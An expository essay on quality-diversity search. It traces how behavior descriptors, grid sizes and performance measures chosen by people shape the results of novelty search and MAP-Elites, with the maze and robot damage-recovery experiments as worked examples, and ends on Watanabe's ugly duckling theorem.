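# Behavior Descriptors in Quality-Diversity Search: How Much People Specify When No Goal Is Set

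## How quality-diversity search works and what it is said to do without

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that return a collection of solutions to a problem, each good of its kind and different from the others. The collection typically contains a few thousand solutions, whereas an ordinary optimization algorithm returns only the best one it found. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes the solutions as differing in "a few user-defined features of interest". The person who ran the search then chooses from the collection.

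Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that solves problems by copying candidate solutions with random changes and keeping the better copies. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) named it in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*. Roboticists were early users. One run can give a six-legged robot a gait for every direction it might need to go, and a robot with a broken leg can try its stored gaits until one works.

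Three terms recur throughout. The search space is the space of everything the algorithm can vary; for a walking robot, that means all settings of the program that drives its legs. The performance measure, which many papers call fitness, is the score by which solutions of the same kind compete, such as walking speed. The behavior descriptor is a short list of numbers that says how a solution behaves, for instance how often each foot touches the ground. The numbers in the descriptor are the axes of the behavior space. (Papers also write "behavior characterization", "feature" or "measure" for the descriptor.)

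Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues state the task in one line. For every point $b$ of the behavior space, find the settings $\theta$ with the highest performance $f_\theta$ among all settings whose descriptor $b_\theta$ equals $b$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} f_\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_\theta = b$$

This looks like a separate optimization problem for each $b$, but nobody knows a setting's descriptor before running it. A search for a gait that turns left will also find many that turn right. A search aimed only at left turns would discard those, while quality-diversity search keeps them. Its central hypothesis, according to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, is that solving all the problems together is likely to be faster than solving them one at a time.

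### Deception

Much of the early motivation came from a problem called deception, in which a performance measure rewards steps that lead to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011) illustrate it in *Abandoning Objectives* with the Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but achieves nothing, because they first have to be pushed together, which looks like a step back. The paper also gives the example of two-legged robots that cannot yet walk. If they earn points for distance, evolution will favor the ones that fall the farthest, and falling farther probably does not lead to walking.

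Lehman and Stanley loosely call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score doesn't reach the goal in a reasonable time. They judge this after the fact, and concede that in general nobody can know how an algorithm will do on a problem without running it.

### Novelty search and the maze

The remedy that Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had proposed in 2008 was to drop the performance measure altogether. In novelty search a candidate earns its score by behaving unlike the candidates before it. The score is the candidate's mean distance, in behavior space, to its $k$ nearest neighbors:

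$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$, drawn from the current population and an archive of past behaviors that were highly novel when they first appeared. If $k = 2$ and the descriptor is the place where a robot stops, a robot whose two nearest neighbors stopped 3 and 5 units away scores 4, and one whose neighbors stopped 0.5 and 1.5 units away scores 1. Neither score depends on how close the robot came to a goal. High-scoring candidates produce offspring. A candidate whose score passes a threshold enters the archive permanently, which discourages the search from returning to behaviors it has already found.

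Lehman and Stanley tested this on two simulated mazes. A robot had 400 time steps to drive from a start to a goal, past cul-de-sacs that led toward the goal. A small neural network steered the robot using six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that gave the direction of the goal. In every condition, the networks were evolved by NEAT, an existing algorithm that starts from small networks and adds nodes and connections over time. Only the score differed. In one condition it was 300 minus the robot's final distance from the goal, in another it was novelty, with $k$ set to 15, and in the control condition it was random. Each condition had 40 runs, each with a population of 250 networks and up to 250,000 evaluations. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

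The descriptor was the robot's final position: two numbers, with no record of the route.

On the easier maze, novelty search and search by distance score both found a solution in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and search by distance score needed 56,334. Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, any successful lineage had to pass through regions where the distance score was much lower. There, search by distance score succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random scoring in 4, and novelty search in 39.

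That result made the method famous, but it is easy to read too much into it, because final position is a descriptor that suits a maze. The task is to reach a certain place, and the descriptor records where the robot ended up, so a search that keeps reaching new places inside closed walls will eventually reach the goal. *Quality Diversity* (2016), an article from the same research group, calls this sort of descriptor "aligned" with quality. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged the dependence in 2008, writing that the novelty measure, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". They recommended the method for problems where a sensible descriptor is easy to think of and the domain itself limits what can happen. The set-up also still used the goal, since the robots' compass pointed at it in every condition and the program had to check each robot against it to know when to stop.

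The 2011 article adds variants on the hard maze that help to show what the descriptor contributed.

- Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty ground. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 runs of 100 and the distance score in 2, a difference that was not significant. Ending somewhere new no longer required learning to get through the maze.
- They replaced final position with the distance score itself, used as a one-number descriptor. The search succeeded in 11 runs of 40. All robots on a circle around the goal now counted as the same, even when walls separated them and they had got there by different routes. (The article puts the baseline for the plain distance score at 4 of 40 in this comparison and at 3 of 40 in the main result.)
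- They made the descriptor far more detailed, sampling the robot's position up to 200 times along the way, which gives 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss.
- They made it coarser, rounding the final position to one square of a grid, and tried 24 grid sizes with 40 runs each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to finish within 500,000 evaluations. The worst grid, with sixteen squares, needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the original figure.

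In this maze, the kind of difference the descriptor recorded mattered a great deal, but its level of detail mattered little. The evidence comes from one maze and some very small networks, and it is outdated as a test of what search algorithms can do, but it still shows where the descriptor enters the search.

Another limitation of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley noted in the first paper, is that nothing pushes it to improve a solution once it has found one.

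### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms bring back the performance measure but restrict its use. Lehman and Stanley did this themselves in 2011 with a version of novelty search in which candidates compete on performance only with their nearest neighbors in behavior space. They reasoned by analogy with ecology that a single speed contest between bacteria and bears would not help find the fastest bacterium.

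Most later work builds on a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites ("multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites"), which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Before it starts, the user chooses a performance measure and the dimensions of the descriptor, then cuts each dimension into intervals, which divides the behavior space into a grid of cells. This grid is the archive, and each cell holds at most one solution. The algorithm then runs as follows.

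1. Generate a batch of random solutions, run each one, and place it in the cell that its descriptor points to. If several land in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick one of the filled cells at random, with equal chances for all.
3. Copy the solution in it with random changes, or mix it with a second solution.
4. Run the new solution and record its descriptor and its performance.
5. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the new solution there. If it is occupied, keep the better of the two and discard the other.
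6. Return to step 2 until the computing budget runs out or the archive is full enough.

The equal chances in step 2 keep the search broad. A slow solution in an unusual cell is as likely to have offspring as the fastest solution in the grid. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four stored solutions back to the start of the search and found that the lines of descent crossed large parts of the grid. This suggests that a poor solution in one cell can be the ancestor of a good one in another.

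"Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites" tested MAP-Elites on three problems and described the results as preliminary. On a small pattern-recognition task for neural networks, with a grid of 512 by 512 cells and 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm even at finding the single best network, the only thing the conventional algorithm was designed to do. On a second problem, designing simulated soft robots, it had no advantage in finding the single best design. It filled far more cells than the other two algorithms, but it spread the same number of trials over many more kinds of robot and was significantly worse at bringing each filled cell up to the best known performance for that cell.

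The soft-robot problem also shows how a researcher's interest becomes an axis of the grid. Clune and others had earlier evolved walking robots from small blocks of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff, bone-like material. The evolved robots rarely used the bone, whatever parameters the researchers tried, and a bonus for bone in the performance measure might have produced too much of it. Mouret and Clune instead made the share of bone one axis and the share of the volume that the body fills the other. Performance was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds. A single run then returned walkers across a wide range of bone content, from a quick, rabbit-like biped to a slow, turtle-like walker with a heavy, stiff back. Among bodies that filled about 7 percent of the volume, it also found upright sheets, one block thick, that nobody had asked for and that moved unusually well because of a quirk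 in the simulator.

### Nine cells, worked through

Mouret and Clune's running example is a search for fast robots that differ in height and weight, and a tiny version of it makes the bookkeeping visible. Suppose the user cuts height into short, medium and tall, and weight into light (under 10 kg), medium and heavy. The performance measure is speed in meters per second. Partway through a run, the archive looks like this:

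| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 1.5 | 1.1 | empty |
| Medium height | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Short | 0.8 | empty | empty |

The algorithm now produces a tall, light robot with a speed of 1.2. It discards this robot because the cell for tall, light robots already holds one with a speed of 1.5. The next robot is short and heavy, with a speed of 0.4. The algorithm stores it because its cell is empty, even though the discarded robot was three times as fast. If the algorithm later produces a short, heavy robot with a speed of 0.6, that robot will replace the one in the cell.

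This outcome depends on where the user drew the lines, not only on the robots themselves. Suppose the discarded robot weighs 9 kg and the one that beat it weighs 4 kg. If the user had split the light column at 5 kg, the archive would now hold both. If the user had measured something other than weight, the two might never have competed.

Coverage and QD-score summarize how a run went. Coverage is the share of the archive's cells that hold a solution. In the example, it rises from 6 of 9 cells (67 percent) to 7 of 9 (78 percent) when the slow, heavy robot goes in. QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the total performance of all solutions in the archive, and it rises from 6.3 to 6.7.

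Mouret and Clune calculate coverage by dividing the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled, since physics may rule out, say, a very short and very heavy robot. They estimate the second number by counting the cells that any run of any algorithm has filled. In the example, coverage would be 7 of 8 if one of the two empty cells were impossible to fill. QD-score combines breadth and quality in one number, so nine cells at 0.5 and three cells at 1.5 both score 4.5. It is also designed for performance values that never fall below zero. A sample archive in the chapter by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues lists performances of −85 and −86, and with values like those every newly filled cell would lower the sum unless someone first shifted the scale. Both measures depend on the descriptor. A coverage of 90 percent means that the search found nearly every kind of robot the grid distinguishes,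 but it doesn't measure variety within a cell.

### What "objective-free" can mean

Writers often describe these methods as search without objectives. The phrase can mean at least three different things, and none of the algorithms above fits all of them.

Searching without a goal can mean having no performance measure. That is true of novelty search but not of MAP-Elites, which needs one for step 5. *Quality Diversity* describes the return of a notion of quality as what separates quality-diversity search from novelty search, where dropping objectives had also meant giving up any way to say in advance what is good or bad.

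Having no goal can mean that the search is not looking for a single best solution. In this sense MAP-Elites has no goal, because it tries to improve every cell and ranks no cell above another. The maze experiments did have one, because they used novelty search to find one robot that reached the end of the maze, and the run ended when it had.

Quality-diversity search is said to need no target behavior named in advance, and this is largely true. No one told the soft-robot search to build a turtle. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026), which concerns the automatic discovery of formulas, values quality-diversity search for a related reason, that people can choose among the results afterwards instead of writing all their preferences into an objective beforehand. But the user of MAP-Elites in effect lists every target before the run begins, one per cell, without knowing which of them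 the search can reach. The nine-cell example had a cell for "tall and light" but none for "jumps instead of walking". A jumping robot might appear, as the upright sheets did, but it would be kept only if it were the fastest for its height and weight, and a slightly quicker walker would replace it. Mouret and Clune name this as a drawback of their own algorithm. Because it cannot add new kinds of cells during a run, they write, it "cannot exhibit open-ended evolution", in which nature keeps creating new niches while filling old ones.

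Quality-diversity methods have changed a lot since 2015, but the role of the descriptor has mostly stayed the same. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) removes the grid of cells and balances a pull toward quality against a push that still spreads solutions apart in a behavior space. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recasts the task as multi-objective optimization but still defines diversity in the behavior space rather than the solution space.

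*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) drastically changes the search space. Instead of varying the thousands of weights of a control network, the search varies a code of only 50 numbers. The code controls a behavioral foundation model, a network trained beforehand on recordings of varied behavior, without any reward, that acts differently for each setting of the code. On tasks where reward is rare, such as moving through a large maze or handling a cube, searching the code kept working, while every method tested that searched the weights directly fell to near-zero performance. Those methods included plain MAP-Elites with its random changes, so the 2015 claims about its power as an optimizer need discounting for problems of this kind. Bendib and colleagues still define a quality-diversity problem by a given performance measure and a given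 descriptor, such as the foot-contact pattern of a walking robot, and their archive is a 50-by-50 grid over the descriptor. The model therefore learned the space to search, but not which differences between behaviors count.

Pugh and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the descriptor was an essential component of all quality-diversity algorithms to date, and *Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity* notes that the notion of a descriptor implies choosing the dimensions on which to measure diversity. A choice counts here as a human specification if a person made it, the problem did not force it, and it changes which solutions the search keeps. In the nine-cell example, height, weight, the 10 kg line and speed all qualify, even though nobody described a particular robot. How much of what such a search returns did people specify? When a model, a crowd of raters or a method without descriptors takes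 over the choosing, does the specification go away or move somewhere harder to see?

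## Listing what people decided in one run: the robot that recovers from damage

The best-known use of MAP-Elites is a six-legged robot that loses a leg and walks again about a minute later. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) first reported the experiment in a draft, *Robots that can adapt like animals*, and *Nature* featured it on its cover in 2015. The run is useful to examine because the team published nearly every setting and because its main appeal was that nobody had told the robot how to cope with damage.

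The method, called Intelligent Trial and Error, has two stages. Before the robot goes into service, MAP-Elites fills a map of gaits in simulation. When the robot's performance later drops by an amount the user can set, a second algorithm uses the map to choose which gaits to try on the damaged robot. People made decisions in both stages.

### Building the map

The robot has 18 motors, three in each leg. Cully and colleagues restricted each motor to a repeating signal with one cycle per second. Three numbers set how far the joint swings, when in the cycle it moves, and how long it stays at the high end. The third motor of each leg does the opposite of the second, which keeps the lower leg vertical. Each leg therefore needs only two signals, and the whole robot needs 36 numbers. Each number can take 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so the search space holds $21^{36}$ controllers, more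 than $10^{47}$.

That is a huge space, but every controller in it repeats the same motion once a second and uses no sensor readings, so none of them can react to a stumble. Cully and colleagues chose a simple controller to make the results easy to follow, but it has limits. In simulated tests on sloping ground, recovery worked well between 10 degrees downhill and 10 degrees uphill and got worse on steeper slopes. They think the likely reasons are the robot's limited sensors and the controller's constraints, which prevent the legs from staying vertical on a slope.

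Forty million trials of five seconds each add up to more than six years of walking, so a simulator was more or less necessary. People still had to choose what to simulate, and they chose an undamaged robot on flat ground. They measured performance as the distance the robot covered in a set direction in five seconds. The descriptor was six numbers, one per leg, giving the share of time that the leg touched the ground. The simulator checked for contact every 30 milliseconds, so a leg that was down in half of the checks scored 0.5.

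Cully and colleagues then limited each of the six numbers to five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. After two weeks of computing on one 16-core machine, the map held about 13,000 gaits, filling roughly 83 percent of the cells.

The search contributed much that people did not specify. In a separate comparison with 20 million trials each, random controllers filled only about 8,600 cells, and their average speed was 0.06 meters per second, against 0.22 for MAP-Elites. In *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, hosted by the French laboratory Loria, the team recalls expecting that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time. The search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows.

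People defined a cell for zero contact on every leg, but they didn't ask for a robot that crawls on its elbows. Judging by the result, their contact measure registered feet and not elbows. If the simulator had counted contact by any part of a leg, the same crawl would have been placed in another cell and competed with ordinary gaits there.

### Searching the map after damage

Thirteen thousand gaits are far too many to try on a broken robot. Cully and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from the values at tried ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It starts from the simulated speeds in the map and corrects them after every real trial:

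$$\mu_t(x) = P(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\left(\mathbf{P}_{1:t} - P(\chi_{1:t})\right)$$

Here $\mu_t(x)$ is the predicted speed of gait $x$ after $t$ trials, and $P(x)$ is its speed in simulation. The bracket holds the surprises so far, meaning the measured speed of each tested gait $\chi$ minus its simulated speed. The terms $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ hold similarities between gaits, and they determine how much of each surprise passes to the gaits that nobody has tried. The similarity of two gaits depends only on $d$, the straight-line distance between their descriptors in behavior space:

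$$k(x_1,x_2) = \left(1+\frac{\sqrt{5}\,d}{\rho}+\frac{5d^2}{3\rho^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{5}\,d}{\rho}\right)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It was 0.4 for this robot.

In an invented example, the predicted speed of the map's fastest gait is 0.30 meters per second, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10, a difference of −0.20. A second gait has the same contact shares except that one leg touches the ground 25 percentage points more of the time, so $d = 0.25$ and the similarity is about 0.75. Its predicted speed falls by 0.15, from 0.28 to 0.13. A third gait is at distance 1, where the similarity is about 0.06, so its predicted speed falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The robot tries the third gait next because its prediction is now higher.

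The algorithm picks the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops when a tested gait reaches 90 percent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait in the map, or after 20 trials. If the distant gait actually runs at 0.24 and no other prediction exceeds 0.25, the search ends after two trials.

The descriptor determined which gaits competed for a cell during the search, and it also determines which gaits one bad trial can rule out during recovery. Ruling out a whole family of gaits at once saves time if they share something that the damage affects. Contact shares suit this well because each axis belongs to one leg and the damage in these tests also hit legs. When Cully and colleagues removed the central-left leg, the gaits that stayed fast were in the part of the map that used that leg least. The coordinates come from the simulated healthy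 robot, so a gait stored as having a leg down half the time keeps those coordinates even after that leg is removed.

People also chose the distance scale $\rho$, which Cully and colleagues call one of the method's most critical parameters. At 0.2, one trial did not noticeably change the prediction for any other gait in the map. At 0.4 it changed 10 percent of the predictions, and at 0.8 it changed 80 percent. They settled on 0.4 after simulated runs in which the robot lost each of its six legs in turn. Loria's page stresses that the robot does not try to anticipate damage. This is true of the map, but $\rho$ was tuned on lost legs, and a lost leg was one of the conditions in the physical tests. The tuning probably did not improve the measured speeds much, because raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the median speed only from 0.25 to 0.22 meters per second. It had more effect on search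 time, since with $\rho$ below 0.25 the search rarely finished within 20 trials.

### How well the robot recovered

Cully and colleagues built eight maps independently and ran the recovery five times with each map in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 physical experiments. They compared the results with those of a classic hand-designed gait in which three legs push while the other three swing forward.

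| Condition | Median speed after the search (m/s) | 5th to 95th percentile | Hand-designed gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.12 |

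In the four conditions with a damaged or missing leg, the robot needed a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. The undamaged robot needed 24 seconds and 3 trials to find its fast gait. Only 2 of the 240 experiments reached the 20-trial limit. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it cannot adapt, and Cully and colleagues say they included it to show that such gaits tend to fail after damage.

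In simulation, the team removed each leg in turn and swapped out parts of the method. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 meters per second. Bayesian optimization, the same kind of model-guided search that the full method uses, reached 0.04 when it searched the 36 controller numbers directly, without a map. A method that makes small test changes to the 36 numbers to estimate which way to adjust them reached 0.02. Neither had found a working gait by then. After 150 trials, they reached 0.08 and 0.06, while the full method reached 0.31.

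The map accounts for most of that gap. Picking gaits from it at random and keeping the best one gave 0.21 after 17 trials. But the map was built from 40 million simulated trials, while the searches without it started from nothing. The comparison shows that a stored library of good gaits helps. It doesn't show whether contact shares were the right way to sort the library, and in a separate simulated test other descriptors, even randomly assembled ones, did nearly as well.

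### The arm, and two cases outside the map

Cully and colleagues repeated the experiment on a robot arm with eight joints in a row. The arm moves in a plane and has to release a ball into a bin. The controller is a set of eight target angles, and the descriptor is the gripper's final x and y position. They divided a working area of 1.4 by 0.7 meters into 20,000 squares, each 7 millimeters wide, and discarded any pose where the arm hit itself. After 20 million simulated trials, each map held more than 11,000 poses.

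The arm had two performance measures. While MAP-Elites built the map, a pose scored well if all joints bent by about the same angle:

$$-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{7}(p_i-m)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the angle of joint $i$ in radians and $m$ is the average angle. Eight joints at 20 degrees score 0, the maximum. Four joints at 40 degrees and four at 0 score −0.12. This has nothing to do with bins, and that was deliberate, because the same map could then serve for a bin anywhere within reach. After the damage, the distance from gripper to bin replaced it.

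Cully and colleagues tried 14 kinds of damage, with joints stuck at 45 degrees, joints permanently off by 45 degrees, or both, and used 15 independently built maps for each. In 12 of the 14 cases, the gripper got within 5 centimeters of the bin's center in every run, with a median below 11 trials. They recorded 31 trials for a run that never got that close. In case 11, 60 percent of runs succeeded, with a median of 31 trials, and in case 12, 80 percent succeeded, with a median of 20. Plain Bayesian optimization on the eight angles generally did worse, although its median accuracy was better in case 11.

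The trouble arose because the map did not contain the poses that would have worked. Cully and colleagues mainly blame the descriptor. They had chosen the gripper's position because it was simple, and they concede that it "does not capture all of the important dimensions of variation of the robot".

The performance measure probably also contributed to the failure. Many poses bring the gripper to the same 7-millimeter square, and the map keeps only the one with the most even bends. When a joint is stuck at 45 degrees, the other joints have to compensate, often by bending unevenly. The search may well have found such poses and discarded them, because the behavior space records only the gripper's position and the map already held a more even pose for the same square. An extra axis for the position of, say, the middle joint would have kept some of these poses, which were needed only because of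 the damage.

Loria's page says that in all 14 conditions the arm "always figured out a way to perform its task". The article's own figures of 60 and 80 percent contradict that. (The page also puts the simulated trials for the six-legged robot at 20 million, where the article has 40 million.)

### A checklist for other runs

Seven kinds of choice come up in both experiments, and they should come up in nearly any run of MAP-Elites.

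| Choice | Six-legged robot | Robot arm | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Share of time each leg touches the ground | Final x and y of the gripper | Which solutions compete with each other |
| Ranges | 0 to 1 | 1.4 m by 0.7 m | What falls off the edge |
| Cell sizes | Five values per axis | Squares of 7 mm | How many similar solutions survive |
| Sensors | Simulated foot contact every 30 ms; a depth camera for real speed | Simulated gripper position; an outside camera for the real one | Which differences register at all |
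| Episode length | 5 seconds | Until the joints reach their targets | Which late failures go unseen |
| Controller form | 36 numbers, one cycle per second | Eight target angles | Which behaviors are possible |
| Performance measure | Distance in a set direction | Evenness of the bends, later distance to the bin | Which solution wins a cell |

The problem forced some of these entries, so they aren't human specifications. The six-legged robot's axes are shares of time, which must lie between 0 and 1, so choosing the axes also fixed their ranges. The arm is 62 centimeters long, and a rectangle of 1.4 by 0.7 meters is about what it can reach. People have to choose a range when the quantity has no natural limits. One of the alternative descriptors measures how far the robot strays from a straight line, and the team had to divide that distance by 20 centimeters, a number they found by experiment,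 to fit the values between 0 and 1.

Cell size depends partly on how many trials the researchers can run. With ten values per axis instead of five, the six-legged robot's map would have had a million cells, and 40 million trials would have averaged 40 per cell instead of about 2,500. But five values per axis is coarse. If the program rounds each share to the nearest of the five, a gait with every leg down 40 percent of the time and one with every leg down 60 percent of the time land in the same cell, and the program keeps only the faster one.

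Performance measures can also include numbers that their names don't suggest. In the benchmarks of Bendib and colleagues, the reward for "walk" on one simulated robot rises with forward speed only up to 2 meters per second, and the reward for "run" only up to 5. Two gaits that both exceed the cap count as equally good in the archive.

The list needs an eighth entry for any run with noisy trials, giving the number of repeats and the way of merging them. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) searches for stretches of ground that trouble a walking controller in different ways. Its descriptor has six axes. Five are ratios computed from the controller's penalties for undesirable behavior, each running from 0 to 1 in ten intervals, and the sixth records whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground, which makes 200,000 cells. The list already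 covers these choices. But tiny changes in the robot's starting state led to very different descriptor values for the same controller on the same terrain, so the researchers ran 20 episodes and needed a rule for combining them. They counted a single pelvis collision in 20 episodes as a yes. If the rule had required ten collisions, some terrains would have moved to another cell.

Cully and colleagues also set a rule for excluding bad measurements. On the physical six-legged robot, the camera software sometimes gave wildly wrong distances when the robot flipped over, so they set every distance below zero or above two meters to zero. The rule is sensible, but it would also have recorded zero for a real gait that covered more than two meters in five seconds. The fastest gait in the simulated maps ran at about 0.4 meters per second, so the rule did no harm here.

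### Is any of this hidden?

Readers of either article learn that a person picked the axes, so it is unfair to call that choice "hidden." Mouret and Clune say in their abstract, and repeat throughout, that the user chooses the dimensions of variation. Cully and colleagues explain the six contact shares in the main text and draw the resulting map.

Cully and colleagues write that a robot's designers "only have to describe" the dimensions and a performance measure, but the run also depended on less visible choices. The five values per axis appear in a figure caption and the methods section, and the 30-millisecond contact check appears in the methods alone. A patient reader can rebuild the run from the text, though some choices come with more argument than others. The team tested $\rho$ at length and compared a dozen descriptors, but it reports no test of whether the five values, the five-second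 trials or the arm's 20,000 squares mattered. Mouret and Clune treat the fineness of the grid as a matter of the user's preference or computing budget, and suggest that a program could start with large cells and split them as time allows.

According to Loria's page about the work, nobody drew up the map by hand, because the robot learns it. That is true of the 13,000 gaits in the map, but people defined the 15,625 cells that hold them. The page also describes the instruction to the simulator as finding as many different ways to walk as possible. The actual instruction was closer to "find the fastest gait for each of these 15,625 patterns of foot contact". A few answers later, the page mentions the percentages of foot contact in the story about the elbows, but a reader who stops before then may think that the robot decided what "different" meant.

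### What later damage-recovery work changed

The experiment is more than a decade old, and later researchers removed some of its choices while adding new ones.

*Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery* (Allard, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2022) stores a six-legged robot's solutions in three layers of maps. A solution in the top layer calls up three solutions from the middle layer, and each of those calls up controllers for single legs. The middle layer also offers a choice of secondary behavior, so a cell no longer has to stand for just one way of doing something, as it did for the arm in cases 11 and 12. However, people have to decide how to split walking into layers.

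APROL, an algorithm from 2020, requires people to list in advance some of the situations that the robot might meet, a step that Cully and colleagues had avoided. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022) describes APROL as choosing among dozens of maps, each built for one of these situations, such as a damaged leg or a different level of friction.

More recently, Kim (2026) questioned the length of the trials, arguing in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* that a gait can look good in a short trial but deteriorate when the robot keeps walking. Kim's method first runs each candidate gait repeatedly in simulation to measure how its quality changes over time. After damage, it tries gaits in bursts of 0.75 seconds, without returning the robot to a starting position between them,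 and then scores the chosen gait over three seconds. Across 108 simulated tasks, the final gait scored 0.106 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the one found by a baseline modeled loosely on Intelligent Trial and Error. The share of very poor final gaits fell by 27.8 percentage points.

This does not settle whether five-second trials misled the 2015 robot. Kim's baseline doesn't reproduce the original method, and it chooses among 24 gaits instead of 13,000. When Kim made his own method rank gaits by their early quality alone, the loss was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The clearest benefit came from treating uncertain predictions with caution. Kim writes that the 24 gaits and the ten-trial limit were budget choices made during development, and that he ran no sweep to see whether other values would do better.

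*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the list of choices. Its system learns on a real four-legged robot from five hours of data, with no hand-built simulator, and an encoder computes the descriptor from readings such as joint angles and body height. After damage, the system beat every method it was compared with in 5 of 9 simulated cases and 3 of 5 real ones. So, at least for this robot, recovery can work reasonably often without hand-written axes.

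People still made other decisions on the checklist. Grillotti and colleagues call their system "critically dependent" on which readings people feed to the encoder. They expect that without readings from the rear-leg joints, the robot would use its rear legs in less varied ways and recover worse when one of them breaks. Their handwritten definition of a safe state requires the robot to stay upright, so a gait like the upside-down crawl of 2015 could not enter their archive.

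## Whether a search for difference must be told which differences count

A program that looks for variety needs a way to tell when two behaviors differ, and in the runs described so far it used features that people had picked. People can't avoid this choice by having the program count every feature equally, as Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved in the 1960s. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that if all features count equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

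### Two feet and sixteen predicates

Suppose a program takes snapshots of a two-legged robot and records two yes/no features, one for whether each foot is on the ground. These features distinguish four kinds of posture: both feet down, left only, right only, and neither.

A predicate is anything that is true or false of a posture, such as "the left foot is down" or "at least one foot is down". Predicates that are true of exactly the same postures count as one, so each predicate amounts to a list of the postures it is true of. Each of the four postures can be on or off the list, which gives $2^4 = 16$ predicates, including one that is always true and one that is never true.

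Four of the 16 are true of both "both feet down" and "left only". Those two postures have to be on the list, and each of the other two can be on or off, which leaves $2 \times 2 = 4$. The same reasoning gives four for every pair of postures.

| True of "both down" and "left only" | True of "both down" and "neither down" |
|---|---|
| The left foot is down | The feet match |
| At least one foot is down | If the left foot is down, so is the right |
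| If the right foot is down, so is the left | If the right foot is down, so is the left |
| Always true | Always true |

For any pair there are also four predicates true only of one posture, four true only of the other, and four true of neither. With $n$ kinds instead of four, any two share $2^{n-2}$ predicates. The philosopher Ben Blumson works through the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* and measures resemblance as the number of shared predicates divided by the number that hold of at least one of the two things:

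$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Any two different things are therefore one-third alike. With infinitely many predicates the fraction is undefined, and some philosophers have blamed infinity for the paradox, but Blumson points out that the finite case is just as absurd. The finite case applies to a computer because it stores a limited number of readings.

What looks contrived depends on the starting vocabulary, even if "if the right foot is down, so is the left" seems obviously contrived and "the left foot is down" seems real. Suppose the program had recorded "the left foot is down" and "the feet match". These two answers contain exactly the same information as recording whether each foot is down. But "the right foot is down" is now the contrived predicate, because it is true if the left foot is down and the feet match, or if the left foot is up and they don't.

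The choice of vocabulary changes which postures look alike. In the original vocabulary, "both down" and "neither down" differ on both features, so they are opposites. In the new one, they share a feature, since the feet match in both, and the opposite of "both down" is "right only". Someone who studies hopping would probably prefer the new vocabulary, because a hopping robot alternates between both feet down and neither.

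Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling theorem and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented color "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the choice of word determines whether we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green or blue.

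One pair of things can be more alike than another, then, only if some predicates weigh more than others.

### Similar in what respect?

Goodman had made nearly the same count in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. If the universe held only three things, he writes, any two of them would belong together to exactly two classes, the pair and the whole trio, so every pair would share two properties.

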